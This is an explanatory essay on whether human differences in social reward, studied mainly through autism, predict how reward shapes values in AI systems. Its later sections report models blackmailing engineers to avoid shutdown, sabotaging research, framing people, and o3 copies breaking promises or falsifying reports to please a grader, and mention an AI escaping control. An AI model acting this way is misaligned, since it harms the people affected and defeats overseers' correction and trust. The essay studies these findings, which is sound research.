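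Most children in every group tried to comfort their parents. Deprivation seems to have made this less common in childhood, though by adulthood the gap between the two groups of adoptees was no longer significant. The answers do not show why some children did not offer comfort. A child might not care, might not notice the sadness, or might not know what to do about it.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, in Romania itself, provides stronger evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assigned young children in institutions either to foster families or to the usual care, so genes cannot easily explain later differences between the groups. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018) reports how the children did at age 12 in a game much like the coin-and-smile task. Players could win between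 zero and four stars by responding quickly. Children who had gone to foster families became more accurate when more stars were at stake, as did children who had never lived in an institution. Children assigned to the usual care improved less.

Upbringing can therefore change how a child responds to reward. *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* describes two small brain-scanning studies that also suggest this. In one, 12 Romanian adoptees had a weak response in the ventral striatum while anticipating money. In the other, 38 children adopted from abroad had a weak response there to happy faces. Both groups differed from their comparison groups in other respects, which could explain the results. Still, researchers who find the same weak response in autistic adults cannot assume it was there from birth.

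*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that, at age 12, children in the Bucharest trial who had received the usual care were 7.2 times as likely as the foster children to score above a cut-off for callous-unemotional traits. Among boys, the effect of foster care seemed to come partly from how caregivers had responded to the child's distress at age three and a half, but not from caregivers' warmth. This is the most direct sign here that upbringing affects how much children care, as well as what they understand. The finding needs confirmation because the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, and a result that depends on a cut-off may come from a few children.

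These institutions are a poor test of the effect of culture alone, because they deprived children of far more than norms and stories. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* cites studies that found smaller brain volumes and disrupted connections in children who had lived in institutions. Quasi-autism also does not explain ordinary autism. It affected more girls than boys, and often came with unusual friendliness towards strangers. Researchers have ruled out ordinary differences in parenting as a primary cause of autism, and *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* considers the Romanian findings of little relevance to autism outside institutions.

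The findings do establish that ordinary early care matters for social development, and probably for concern about others. Most autistic people in the studies of values presumably had such care. Their values may have withstood a change in reward only because little else about their early lives was unusual.

### Reading minds by another route

Compensation could also hide the effect of a difference in reward or social instinct. The best-known evidence for it comes from Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009), in *Mindblind Eyes*, who tested adults with Asperger syndrome. The Transmitter's *Social spontaneity* reports that all 19 could correctly answer questions about what a character falsely believes. Senju and colleagues wanted to know whether they would also keep track of someone's beliefs when nobody had asked them to. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes the video used in this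 series of studies:

1. An actor watches a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes.
2. A phone rings behind the actor, who turns round. Meanwhile the puppet moves the ball to the other box, then removes it altogether.
3. The actor turns back, and an eye tracker records where the viewer looks before the actor reaches for the ball.

A viewer who has kept track of the actor's belief should look towards the first box, where the actor last saw the ball. The adults with Asperger syndrome looked about equally often at different places. They could work out a false belief when someone asked about it, but apparently did not do so unprompted. They may have answered the questions using language or careful reasoning.

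Heyes proposed another explanation, in which no viewer reads the actor's mind. The turning head might distract non-autistic viewers, so they miss the ball being moved and look where they themselves think it is. Autistic viewers might pay less attention to the head and see the ball leave. Senju's team could not exclude this, partly because they showed each viewer a single test video and had no matching video in which the actor's belief was true.

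Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, added more trials and matching videos, and tested 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults. The two groups did equally well on a harder test with explicit questions. They also paid attention to the same events in the videos, which counts against Heyes's explanation. But the autistic adults again failed to look ahead to where the actor would mistakenly reach.

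The measure remains doubtful. Many teams have failed to repeat the original result with infants, and the researchers who first reported it now advise against using the task with them. *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent studies have failed to find spontaneous tracking of beliefs even in neurotypical adults. The difference between the groups is probably real, since more than one team has found it, but its size is uncertain.

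If this finding is real, it is some of the best evidence for the missing-instincts argument, because autistic people seem to need effort to do something that most people do automatically. It also shows the argument's limits, since the same adults understood the character's belief when they had a reason to think about it.

In 2017, Lucy Livingston and Francesca Happé developed a general account of compensation, in which a person compensates when their behaviour improves although the underlying difference remains. Compensation may be shallow, as when someone learns to laugh whenever others laugh, or deep, as when someone finds a different, flexible way to work out why the joke is funny. Livingston and colleagues later compared autistic adolescents who did equally badly on a test of understanding other minds but differed in their social skills. Those with better social skills tended to have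 higher IQs and better planning and self-control, but also reported more anxiety.

Good behaviour can therefore give a misleading impression of how someone's mind works. Wu and colleagues point out that people who compensate well are less likely to be diagnosed. Some of the people who could teach us most about compensation may never be in the autistic group of any study.

### Camouflaging and its costs

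Compensation overlaps with camouflaging, which means hiding autistic traits or copying typical behaviour. In a 2017 survey by Laura Hull and colleagues, autistic adults commonly said that they camouflaged to fit in or to form relationships, and that it exhausted them. Some felt that it threatened their sense of who they were. Wu and colleagues also describe compensation as having serious drawbacks.

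Camouflaging could weaken the robustness argument. Autistic people who learn to imitate typical manners might also learn to imitate typical values, and a questionnaire would not distinguish imitated values from real ones. The evidence on values makes this unlikely as a general explanation. Someone copying the majority would presumably copy its respect for authority and loyalty to groups, yet autistic people in two large studies tended to give these less weight, at least among women in one of them. Someone trying to make a good impression should also make more moral choices when watched than when alone, but the autistic participants in Brazil did not.

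Camouflaging may still account for some individual answers, most likely those where the expected answer is obvious and the person loses nothing by giving it.

### Learning to understand and coming to care

In *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, Byrnes conjectures that some autistic people use general intelligence to build their model of others. This conjecture fits the eye-tracking results well. Someone with such a model could use it to answer a question about the actor's belief, even if it didn't run unprompted while they watched a video. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on autism, thinks such a model lacks the usual link to innate feelings. Someone who relied on it might reach the right conclusion about another person without feeling anything in response.

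Compensation explains how an autistic person could come to understand people without the usual instincts, but not why that person would care about them. People with psychopathy, for example, often understand others reasonably well but care little about them.

Suppose the autistic woman learns at fifteen that a friend who says "I'm fine" and then goes quiet is usually upset. The next time it happens, she visits her friend. She knows from the lesson that her friend is unhappy, but the lesson gives her no reason to care. A school bully could learn the same lesson and use it to choose a victim. So if she visits for her friend's sake, her concern must come from somewhere else, and the lesson only helps her act on it.

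It therefore matters why she learned. If she was lonely and wanted friends, she found company rewarding, and her kindness is little evidence of what happens without that reward. If she wanted other children to stop bullying her, she had a reason to learn typical behaviour, but that motive alone would more naturally lead to camouflaging than to concern for others. Curiosity could make her an expert on people without making her care much about what happens to them. If she studied people because she kept hurting them by accident and hated it, she cared about them before she understood them, most likely because her sympathy was intact.

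None of these motives is strong evidence that values survive the loss of the reward behind them. The most useful case would be someone who began to study people for a selfish or neutral reason and later came to care about them. Someone might learn to read colleagues to keep a job, become better at noticing their troubles, and gradually come to care about those troubles. But an intact capacity for sympathy would produce the same change once the person knew about the troubles. Interviews could establish how often people recall such a change, but not what caused it.

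### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the other routes matter. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

We can assume even odds that human values are robust to changes in reward. If they are robust, there is a 0.95 chance that autistic people would have the ordinary human values that researchers observe. If they are not, the chance depends on whether anything else could produce those values. We can set it at 0.2 if there are no other routes, and at 0.8 if culture and deliberate learning are available.

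| | No other routes | Culture and learning available |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the observed values if values are robust | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of the observed values if they are not | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio of the two chances | 4.75 | 1.19 |
| **Belief in robustness after the observation** | **83%** | **54%** |

Because the starting odds are even, the probability after the observation is 0.95 divided by the sum of the two chances. This gives 0.95 ÷ 1.15, or 83%, in the first case and 0.95 ÷ 1.75, or 54%, in the second. The same observation is weaker evidence in the second case because the autistic people's values would have been likely anyway.

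Collecting more studies of the same kind would not solve the problem. With a ratio of 1.19, raising the belief from 50% to 82% would take about nine independent observations. But nine comparisons of autistic people with their neighbours would not count as independent, because shared culture could explain all nine results. A single study that compared both groups across very different societies might be worth more.

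The figure of 0.8 is the most open to dispute. Someone who believes culture teaches people to care would keep it high, and the Bucharest results on callousness give that view some support. The figure should be lower for someone who believes culture and effort mainly teach people how to understand others and talk about right and wrong. At 0.5, the belief in robustness would be 66%. For a machine, the important question is which of these routes it would have. A machine that learned from human writing would have at least part of the cultural route.

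## Whether differences among humans can predict minds unlike any human

Suppose researchers had measured social reward and values in the same people, ruled out teaching and effort as explanations, and found that people with very different social rewards cared about much the same things. The robustness argument would then have passed every check so far. This would be an important discovery about people, but it would be informative about AI only if findings about differences among people also hold for minds that are not human.

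### What every human shares

Autistic and non-autistic people are alike in far more ways than they differ. They have human bodies, which get hungry, tired and hurt. Their brains have the same overall plan, and they share most innate drives. As children, they all needed adults' care for years to survive, and they think and talk at roughly the same speed. They also live among people of roughly equal power, since even a dictator has to sleep and depends on guards.

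Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that human social instincts have always come with a human body, human culture and human speed, so the same instincts might produce different behaviour in an AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems.

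Any of these shared conditions could help keep human values similar. The woman in the invented case may refuse to lie partly because she has spent her life among equals who could catch her. Her brother has too, so comparing them could not reveal the effect, just as it could not reveal the effect of their shared culture.

### Range restriction

Even if only reward mattered, a study of people would cover only a narrow range of rewards. Psychologists call this problem range restriction, and they know it best from entrance exams. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) mentions that Austria selects medical students by exam alone. A study of how well the exam predicts success can follow only the students who passed. Their scores are all fairly high, so the differences between them reveal little about who will do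 well, even if the exam predicts success well across all applicants.

In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 people whose test scores had a correlation of 0.60 with their later performance, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When they kept only the people whose scores were in the top half, the correlation fell to 0.398.

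A standard formula estimates the original correlation from the reduced one:

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

- **r** is the correlation in the narrow sample.
- **u** is the standard deviation of the cause in the wider population, divided by its standard deviation in the narrow sample.
- **r′** is the estimated correlation in the wider population.

In Dunbar and Linn's example, the formula raises 0.398 to 0.577, close to the true figure.

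Suppose that the correlation between social reward and some value is only 0.1 among people, and that social reward varies ten times as widely among possible AI systems as among people. Then r is 0.1, u is 10, and r′, the correlation among possible AI systems, is 1 ÷ √1.99, or about 0.71.

A correlation of 0.1 means that reward accounts for 0.1², or 1%, of the variance in values. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if rewards vary ten times as widely and each unit of reward has the same effect as before, the variance due to reward grows 100-fold, from 0.01 to 1.00. The variance due to everything else stays at 0.99. Reward then accounts for about half of the total, so the correlation is about the square root of one half, or 0.71.

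| Range of rewards compared with the human range (u) | Estimated correlation (r′) | Share of variance due to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 99% |

Nobody knows the right value of u for AI systems, and the ones in the table are only illustrations. They show that a cause can have almost no noticeable effect among people and still be the main cause of differences in a more varied population. With a correlation of 0.1, a person whose social reward is one standard deviation below average would differ from the average in values by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice. If the same effect continued that far, a mind 30 human standard deviations below average in social reward would differ in values by three standard deviations. Only about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations from the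 average in a given direction.

A study that found no relation would not solve the problem. If a study of 200 people found a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. With u at 10, the formula turns these limits into −0.81 and 0.81. The study would be good evidence that ordinary differences in reward matter little among people, but the correlation in a population of much more varied minds could still be almost anything.

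### Why the correction can fail

The formula is reliable only if three conditions hold. The relation must be a straight line, so that an extra unit of reward has the same effect at every level. Values must scatter equally widely around the line at every point. And whatever narrowed the sample must have acted only through the measured cause.

The effect of altitude on thinking, for example, does not follow a straight line. Among people who live between sea level and 500 metres, altitude has almost no effect on how clearly they think. A straight line fitted to their test scores would predict little trouble at the top of Everest, where climbers without extra oxygen struggle to reason. More measurements below 500 metres would make the line more precise but would not improve the prediction for Everest.

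Byrnes argues that a trace of Sympathy Reward would have no effect on an AI, whereas an overwhelming amount might lead it to force pleasure on everyone, perhaps by strapping people to tables and giving them heroin. If he is right, an AI would need an amount somewhere in between to treat people well. Its treatment of people would then improve and later worsen as Sympathy Reward increased, which a straight line cannot describe.

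The formula can be wrong even when it extrapolates only a little. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested it on records from 913 schoolchildren. They built six data sets that broke the formula's conditions, removed some of the children from each, and compared its estimates with the true correlations. In five sets, the corrected figure was more accurate than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, where the line became steeper at high scores, the correction usually made the estimate less accurate. Some estimates were wrong by as much as 37% even when 70% of the children remained.

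If test scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top 70% gives a u of only about 1.4. When a correction is that far off so close to the original sample, there is little reason to trust one with a u of 10.

Pfaffel and colleagues are more positive about the formula, because research has generally found corrected figures to be less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the formula's conditions aren't met. But researchers can also correct too much. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that researchers on hiring had systematically overcorrected, and that the methods employers use to choose staff predict performance considerably less well than those researchers had thought.

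The formula is therefore a useful warning about weak correlations among people, but it can't predict what an AI would value. The warning also applies to the missing-instincts argument, because the difficulty it extrapolates might stop growing, or even shrink, in a machine much better than any person at building explicit models of people.

### Transporting a result to another population

Range restriction is a problem even when the wider population works in the same way as the narrow one, and an AI might not work in the same way as humans. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) study when a causal effect is "transportable", meaning that researchers who measured it by experiment in one population can apply it to another, where they can only observe.

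In the first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. Suppose it cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, it cures 20% of patients there. If 80% of New Yorkers are older, the researchers can reweight the results and predict that it would cure 26% in New York (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%). The prediction depends on the treatment working equally well in both cities for people of the same age.

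In the second example, the researchers have recorded how well people speak the language but not how old they are. Language skill has no effect on the treatment, but it tends to go with age. The prediction needs adjusting if New Yorkers have different scores because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learn the language earlier. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

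Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a diagram of causes, with a mark at each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Researchers assume that the unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. If they have to mark every mechanism, no results carry over from one population to the other. In *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (2016), Bareinboim and Pearl mention a familiar case of the same problem: biologists often experiment on animals in place of human subjects.

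A rough version of such a diagram for values might look like this:

| Mechanism | Autistic and non-autistic people | People and a brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | Modestly different, at least in some people | Whatever the programmers choose |
| Method of learning | Largely the same | Similar by definition |
| Body and childhood | Largely the same | Probably very different |
| Culture | Largely the same | Partly the same, if it learns from people or their writing |
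| Power over others | Roughly equal | Possibly very unequal |

A comparison of autistic and non-autistic people involves few differences, and a comparison of people with a brain-like AGI involves several. An AI that learned by an entirely different method would add another.

Reweighting also has a limit. According to the review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, several methods for transporting results assume "positivity", which roughly means that every kind of individual in the new population could also have appeared in the original study. If New York had residents aged 150 and Los Angeles had none, reweighting the Los Angeles results could not predict how the treatment would affect those residents. Artificial minds raise the same problem, because no study of people has included anyone who never had a body or a childhood.

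If people and a brain-like AGI learn in the same way, a discovery about that way of learning could apply to both, despite such differences. One candidate is Byrnes's claim that a brain unlearns a desire once reward stops supporting it. Listing the differences is therefore not enough to show that nothing carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list threats to a conclusion rather than state the assumptions that would justify it, because listing threats looks prudent.

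By contrast, "autistic people are kind" describes the combined result of every mechanism in the table. Even if it is true of people, a difference in any one of those mechanisms could make it false of an AI.

### Two kinds of safety argument

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments for trusting an AI with human-like social instincts. In the easy one, the AI is inside the human range in every respect, so we can expect from it whatever we see in people. In the hard one, researchers first work out exactly how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, then use this theory to decide which human features an AI must have.

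He thinks we will not be able to use the easy argument. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists are also unlikely to copy the relevant circuits perfectly, and he suggests it may be more realistic to hope they understand the 20% of them that explains 80% of human social behaviour. Programmers could also give an AGI ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain.

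That last possibility is an example of range restriction. Byrnes sees no obvious relation between intelligence and kindness among people. He thinks the mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and good, while the physicist William Shockley was brilliant but far from good. Even if researchers established how intelligence and morality are related in people, he would be reluctant to apply the result to minds far more intelligent than any person.

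The hard argument needs a theory that Byrnes compares to a whole textbook nobody has written yet. It would have to explain why a loving family is not enough. People have occasionally raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth as members of the family, sometimes leading to terrible injuries. The theory would also have to cover what happens after childhood. Parents often shape a child's behaviour successfully until the child moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit them better. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its programmers released it.

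The robustness argument goes from people to a system outside the human range, so the easy argument cannot support it. Evidence from autism could still help with the hard argument by testing theories. For example, if a theory implied that anyone less drawn to faces in infancy would grow up callous, a few well-studied autistic people could refute it. Studies of psychopathy could test theories about sympathy in the same way. An alignment researcher would then rely on whichever theory survived, rather than on a direct comparison between autistic people and machines.

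### The case for learning from human lives

Pope and Turner, who developed shard theory, are much more optimistic about human evidence. They think the best evidence for how values form is what people learn within their own lifetimes.

Alignment researchers often reason from evolution, which favoured genes that left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. They infer that training an AI towards one goal may produce an AI that pursues a different one. Pope objects that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping the brain's reward circuits and its way of learning, which then produced values through experience. AI developers also choose a reward, a way of learning and a training environment, so Pope thinks AI training is more like a single human life than like evolution.

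Researchers can also study billions of human lives, each with slightly different rewards and experiences, whereas the human species evolved only once. Pope once gave rough weights to the evidence about how an AI's goals will relate to its training: about 66% to human learning, 4% to evolution, and 30% to everything else, including economics and existing machine learning results. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply.

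Pope claims that the values people end up with are predictably related to the rewards they have had. Someone who grew up loving dogs and became enormously powerful would probably not get rid of dogs. He does not claim that people come to want reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed everyone else.

In his AXRP interview, Pope gave another reason to study how values form. Nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so he would prefer to copy the process that produces them. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more accurately than a second painter could, but the painter also reproduces some of the brushstrokes' texture and the paint's smell without trying, which helps if those turn out to matter. Turner once saw people as complicated hacks that offered little evidence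 about alignment, but he now thinks researchers dismiss them too quickly.

A critic in a forum discussion replied that the brain's reward circuitry hardly varies from person to person. People may turn out well under many upbringings because evolution has given them circuits that produce compassion in nearly any environment. AI developers would have to find a reward function that does the same, and the critic thought their search would resemble evolution more than childhood.

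Pope answered with his example of people born blind. He added that no reward circuit can produce compassion directly, and that it can only reward actions that probably came from it. He concluded that the problem cannot be so hard, since this "very dumb approach" works in people.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because the approach has worked only in brains that evolution had already equipped for it. The wolves and chimpanzees grew up with human families and did not acquire human values. They are imperfect evidence too, since they differ from children both in their ability to learn and in their rewards. But they come from outside the human range, and even billions of human lives provide no evidence about what happens there.

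The critic and Byrnes, who thinks people's social drives vary hugely, can both be right if people have nearly the same set of drives in different strengths. The engineers who build an AI could leave out some of those drives altogether or add new ones.

Pope is probably right that a human life is a better guide than evolution to how an AI will form values, at least if the AI learns as people do. But it may still be a poor guide on some questions. Human lives can show what happens when a familiar drive is somewhat stronger or weaker, but they are much less informative about what happens when several drives are missing.

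### An AI near the edge of human temperament

Human variation would be more useful if engineers deliberately built an AI that resembled some real people. Byrnes proposes something close to this in his 2026 essay. He assumes that one group has built a brain-like AGI that is indifferent to human welfare, that others will soon be able to do the same, and that attempts to pause AI development have failed. In this scenario, the group asks him what reward function to use.

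His favourite answer is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would care more about being right than about pleasing people. It could read every book and website but not change them. Its task would be to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI, and to explain the options to people.

Byrnes uses "nerd" to mean someone who loves working things out and insists on sharing the answer, even with people who would rather not hear it. He offers himself as an example. The word does not mean an autistic person. Clinicians do not diagnose autism by this trait, and a person can have either without the other.

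Byrnes thinks such a temperament can develop in two ways, which he illustrates with a man, Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. In the "person-first" route, Bob might start because people he admires love wine and he wants them to think well of him. In the "desire-first" route, he might start because he loves the taste, then come to admire others who share his enthusiasm and take pride in being like them.

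Byrnes would prefer an AI to start with a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might then come to take pride in being truthful, as he believes he did himself. If it learned honesty by seeking a particular person's approval, it might learn only to *seem* honest, because seeming honest is what earns the approval.

For this design, engineers could learn from people who already have the temperament. Researchers could study how it develops and what makes some truth-seekers dishonest or cruel. Byrnes plans to begin by comparing the large literature on personality with his theory of innate drives. He thinks people differ in personality largely because their innate drives differ in strength. He compares the genes behind those differences to an AGI's source code, and an adult's character to the trained system. He adds that nobody yet understands in detail how one leads to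 the other.

Byrnes writes of his proposal, "I hate it and expect it to fail," but every other plan he can think of seems worse to him. He suspects he likes it partly because the temperament is so familiar. Disagreeable nerds disagree with one another, so the AI's advice might be wrong, and people might ignore it even if it were right. If the AI cared too little about the future, it would not concentrate on what matters, and if it cared too much, it might escape human control and act alone. He tentatively thinks there is a safe level of concern in between, because some people seem to have found it.

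Part of Byrnes's hope also depends on the AI going beyond the human range. For its advice to be better than what existing nerds can give, he suggests giving it a *superhuman* drive for truth as well as superhuman ability, and he imagines it thinking a hundred times as fast as he does. Each of these changes would make the AI more useful, but would also make evidence from real people a poorer guide to its behavior.

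The most worrying difference is in power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. He asks whether this kind of honesty would survive in a machine too capable for anyone to catch. He argues that it might, because his own honesty doesn't seem to depend on other people's reactions. He worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he's right, even if they think less of him for it. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

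Byrnes concludes that motives such as pride in one's honesty can survive extreme inequality of power, but only in some kinds of mind. His evidence is weak because neither of his examples involves such inequality. Lee had colleagues, rivals and voters, and Byrnes himself has spent his life among people who could catch him being dishonest.

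## How reward shapes values in trained AI systems

Language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Engineers can save a copy of one partway through its training, change one thing, and train it again. This is close to raising the same child twice with different rewards, which nobody can do. Several teams published experiments of this kind in 2026. For AI as companies build it now, these experiments are more direct evidence about reward and values than any study of people.

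### From predicting text to earning reward

In the first stage of its training, a language model gets no reward in the usual sense. It learns to predict how human writing continues. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the word that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. The writing includes apologies, court judgments, advice columns and quarrels, so predicting it well takes a good deal of knowledge about what people expect of one another.

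*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) points out that a model that predicts text well is not necessarily safe to use. It can continue a threat as fluently as an apology. Developers therefore usually train it to imitate example conversations and then use reinforcement learning.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, two of them are correct, and a correct answer scores 1. The average score is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training procedure then makes answers like the correct ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less probable. The scores can come from several sources:

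- **Human raters** compare answers. Developers often train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions become the score.
- **Automatic graders** check something definite, such as whether a program passes its tests.
- **Written principles** guide another AI model, which judges the answers in place of a person. Anthropic's 2023 "constitution" for Claude drew partly on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that such a document is an input to training, not a statement of how the model will finally behave.

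Values enter this process only indirectly. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences instead of defining values. A rater who picks the politer of two answers has expressed a preference, but may not have considered whether politeness matters more than accuracy.

### How the score differs from innate reward

A language model takes in a huge amount of human culture before it gets any reward, whereas a baby has innate reward from birth and takes in a culture over the following years. By the time reward is applied, the model can already write like a very good person or a dishonest one, and reward strengthens some of what it has already learned. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate how much this starting point can matter.

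Graders also usually score what a model writes, whereas in Byrnes's account a person can get a reward from a thought alone, such as realising that a remark was a compliment. If someone follows a model's medical advice and falls ill a week later, the score the answer got in training doesn't change, but a doctor with ordinary sympathy who had given the same advice would feel terrible. Scores from human raters are therefore more like Approval Reward than Sympathy Reward.

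Reward normally stops when training ends. Byrnes thinks a brain unlearns a desire that reward no longer supports, but the connections inside a released language model usually stay fixed, so its habits cannot fade in this way. It could keep human-like concerns or bad habits without further reward.

### Culture without innate reward, or neither

An argument about the values of "AI" may therefore be about either of two very different systems. A language model has absorbed much of human culture but has never had human innate reward. A brain-like AGI would have whatever innate reward its programmers chose, and it might learn mainly from its own experience, so it could lack both human culture and human innate reward. The two systems would differ less if the AGI read as much as a language model does.

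Nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI yet. The nearest substitute is a reinforcement learning agent that is trained on no text and learns only by acting, often in a simple game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It acquired the wrong goal even though its reward was right, which is a reason to doubt that copying human reward would be enough to produce human values.

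Researchers cannot yet predict such mistakes in a principled way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied them by comparing agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Teaching a model why

Human culture can also teach a language model to behave badly. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. They considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged it, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When the model had software tools and faced an unfamiliar situation, it apparently relied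 on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues took this as evidence that rewards had not caused it. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewards for coding and other work.

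The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training. In this comparison, the model learned only by imitating examples, without reward. The figures are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
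| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times as large, even though the AI in them faced no temptation itself. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Training on the advice examples also led to better results in a broader audit than training on examples built to resemble the tests.

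In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further runs, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit Millidge's view that values come largely from language. They support the robustness argument's conclusion for language models, but not its reasoning, because the models' values may have come from the text they were trained on.

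### Behaving well for the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend, so good behaviour cannot show whether a model is reward-seeking. Similarly, a student who works to please the examiner may get the same marks as one who works to understand the subject. Telling the model about a grader's preferences and watching what it does is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test.

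The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training.
2. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another version on documents with these preferences swapped.
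3. They gave each version a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents where the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents where the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **16 points** | **78 points** |

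The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the most informative figure. The late copy kept the promise when it believed the grader wanted it to, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The team found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

They also tested preferences with no moral importance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The copies' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, which makes it unlikely that later copies were simply better at absorbing documents. On two of the four main coding tests, though, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

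The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic grading, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and the model in the original study differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differed.

Byrnes fears that an AI that learned honesty by seeking approval might learn only to *seem* honest, and the late copy of o3 behaved much as he would expect. The autistic adults, by contrast, gave as much to charity alone as in front of an observer. If this is the effect of a weaker response to approval, then too much approval-based reward may be more dangerous for a language model than too little.

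### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that no grader rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, it takes a simple form:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

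- **s** is how much of the trait an answer has.
- **ω** is the answer's probability after a training step, divided by its probability before.
- **ΔT** is the change in the average level of the trait.

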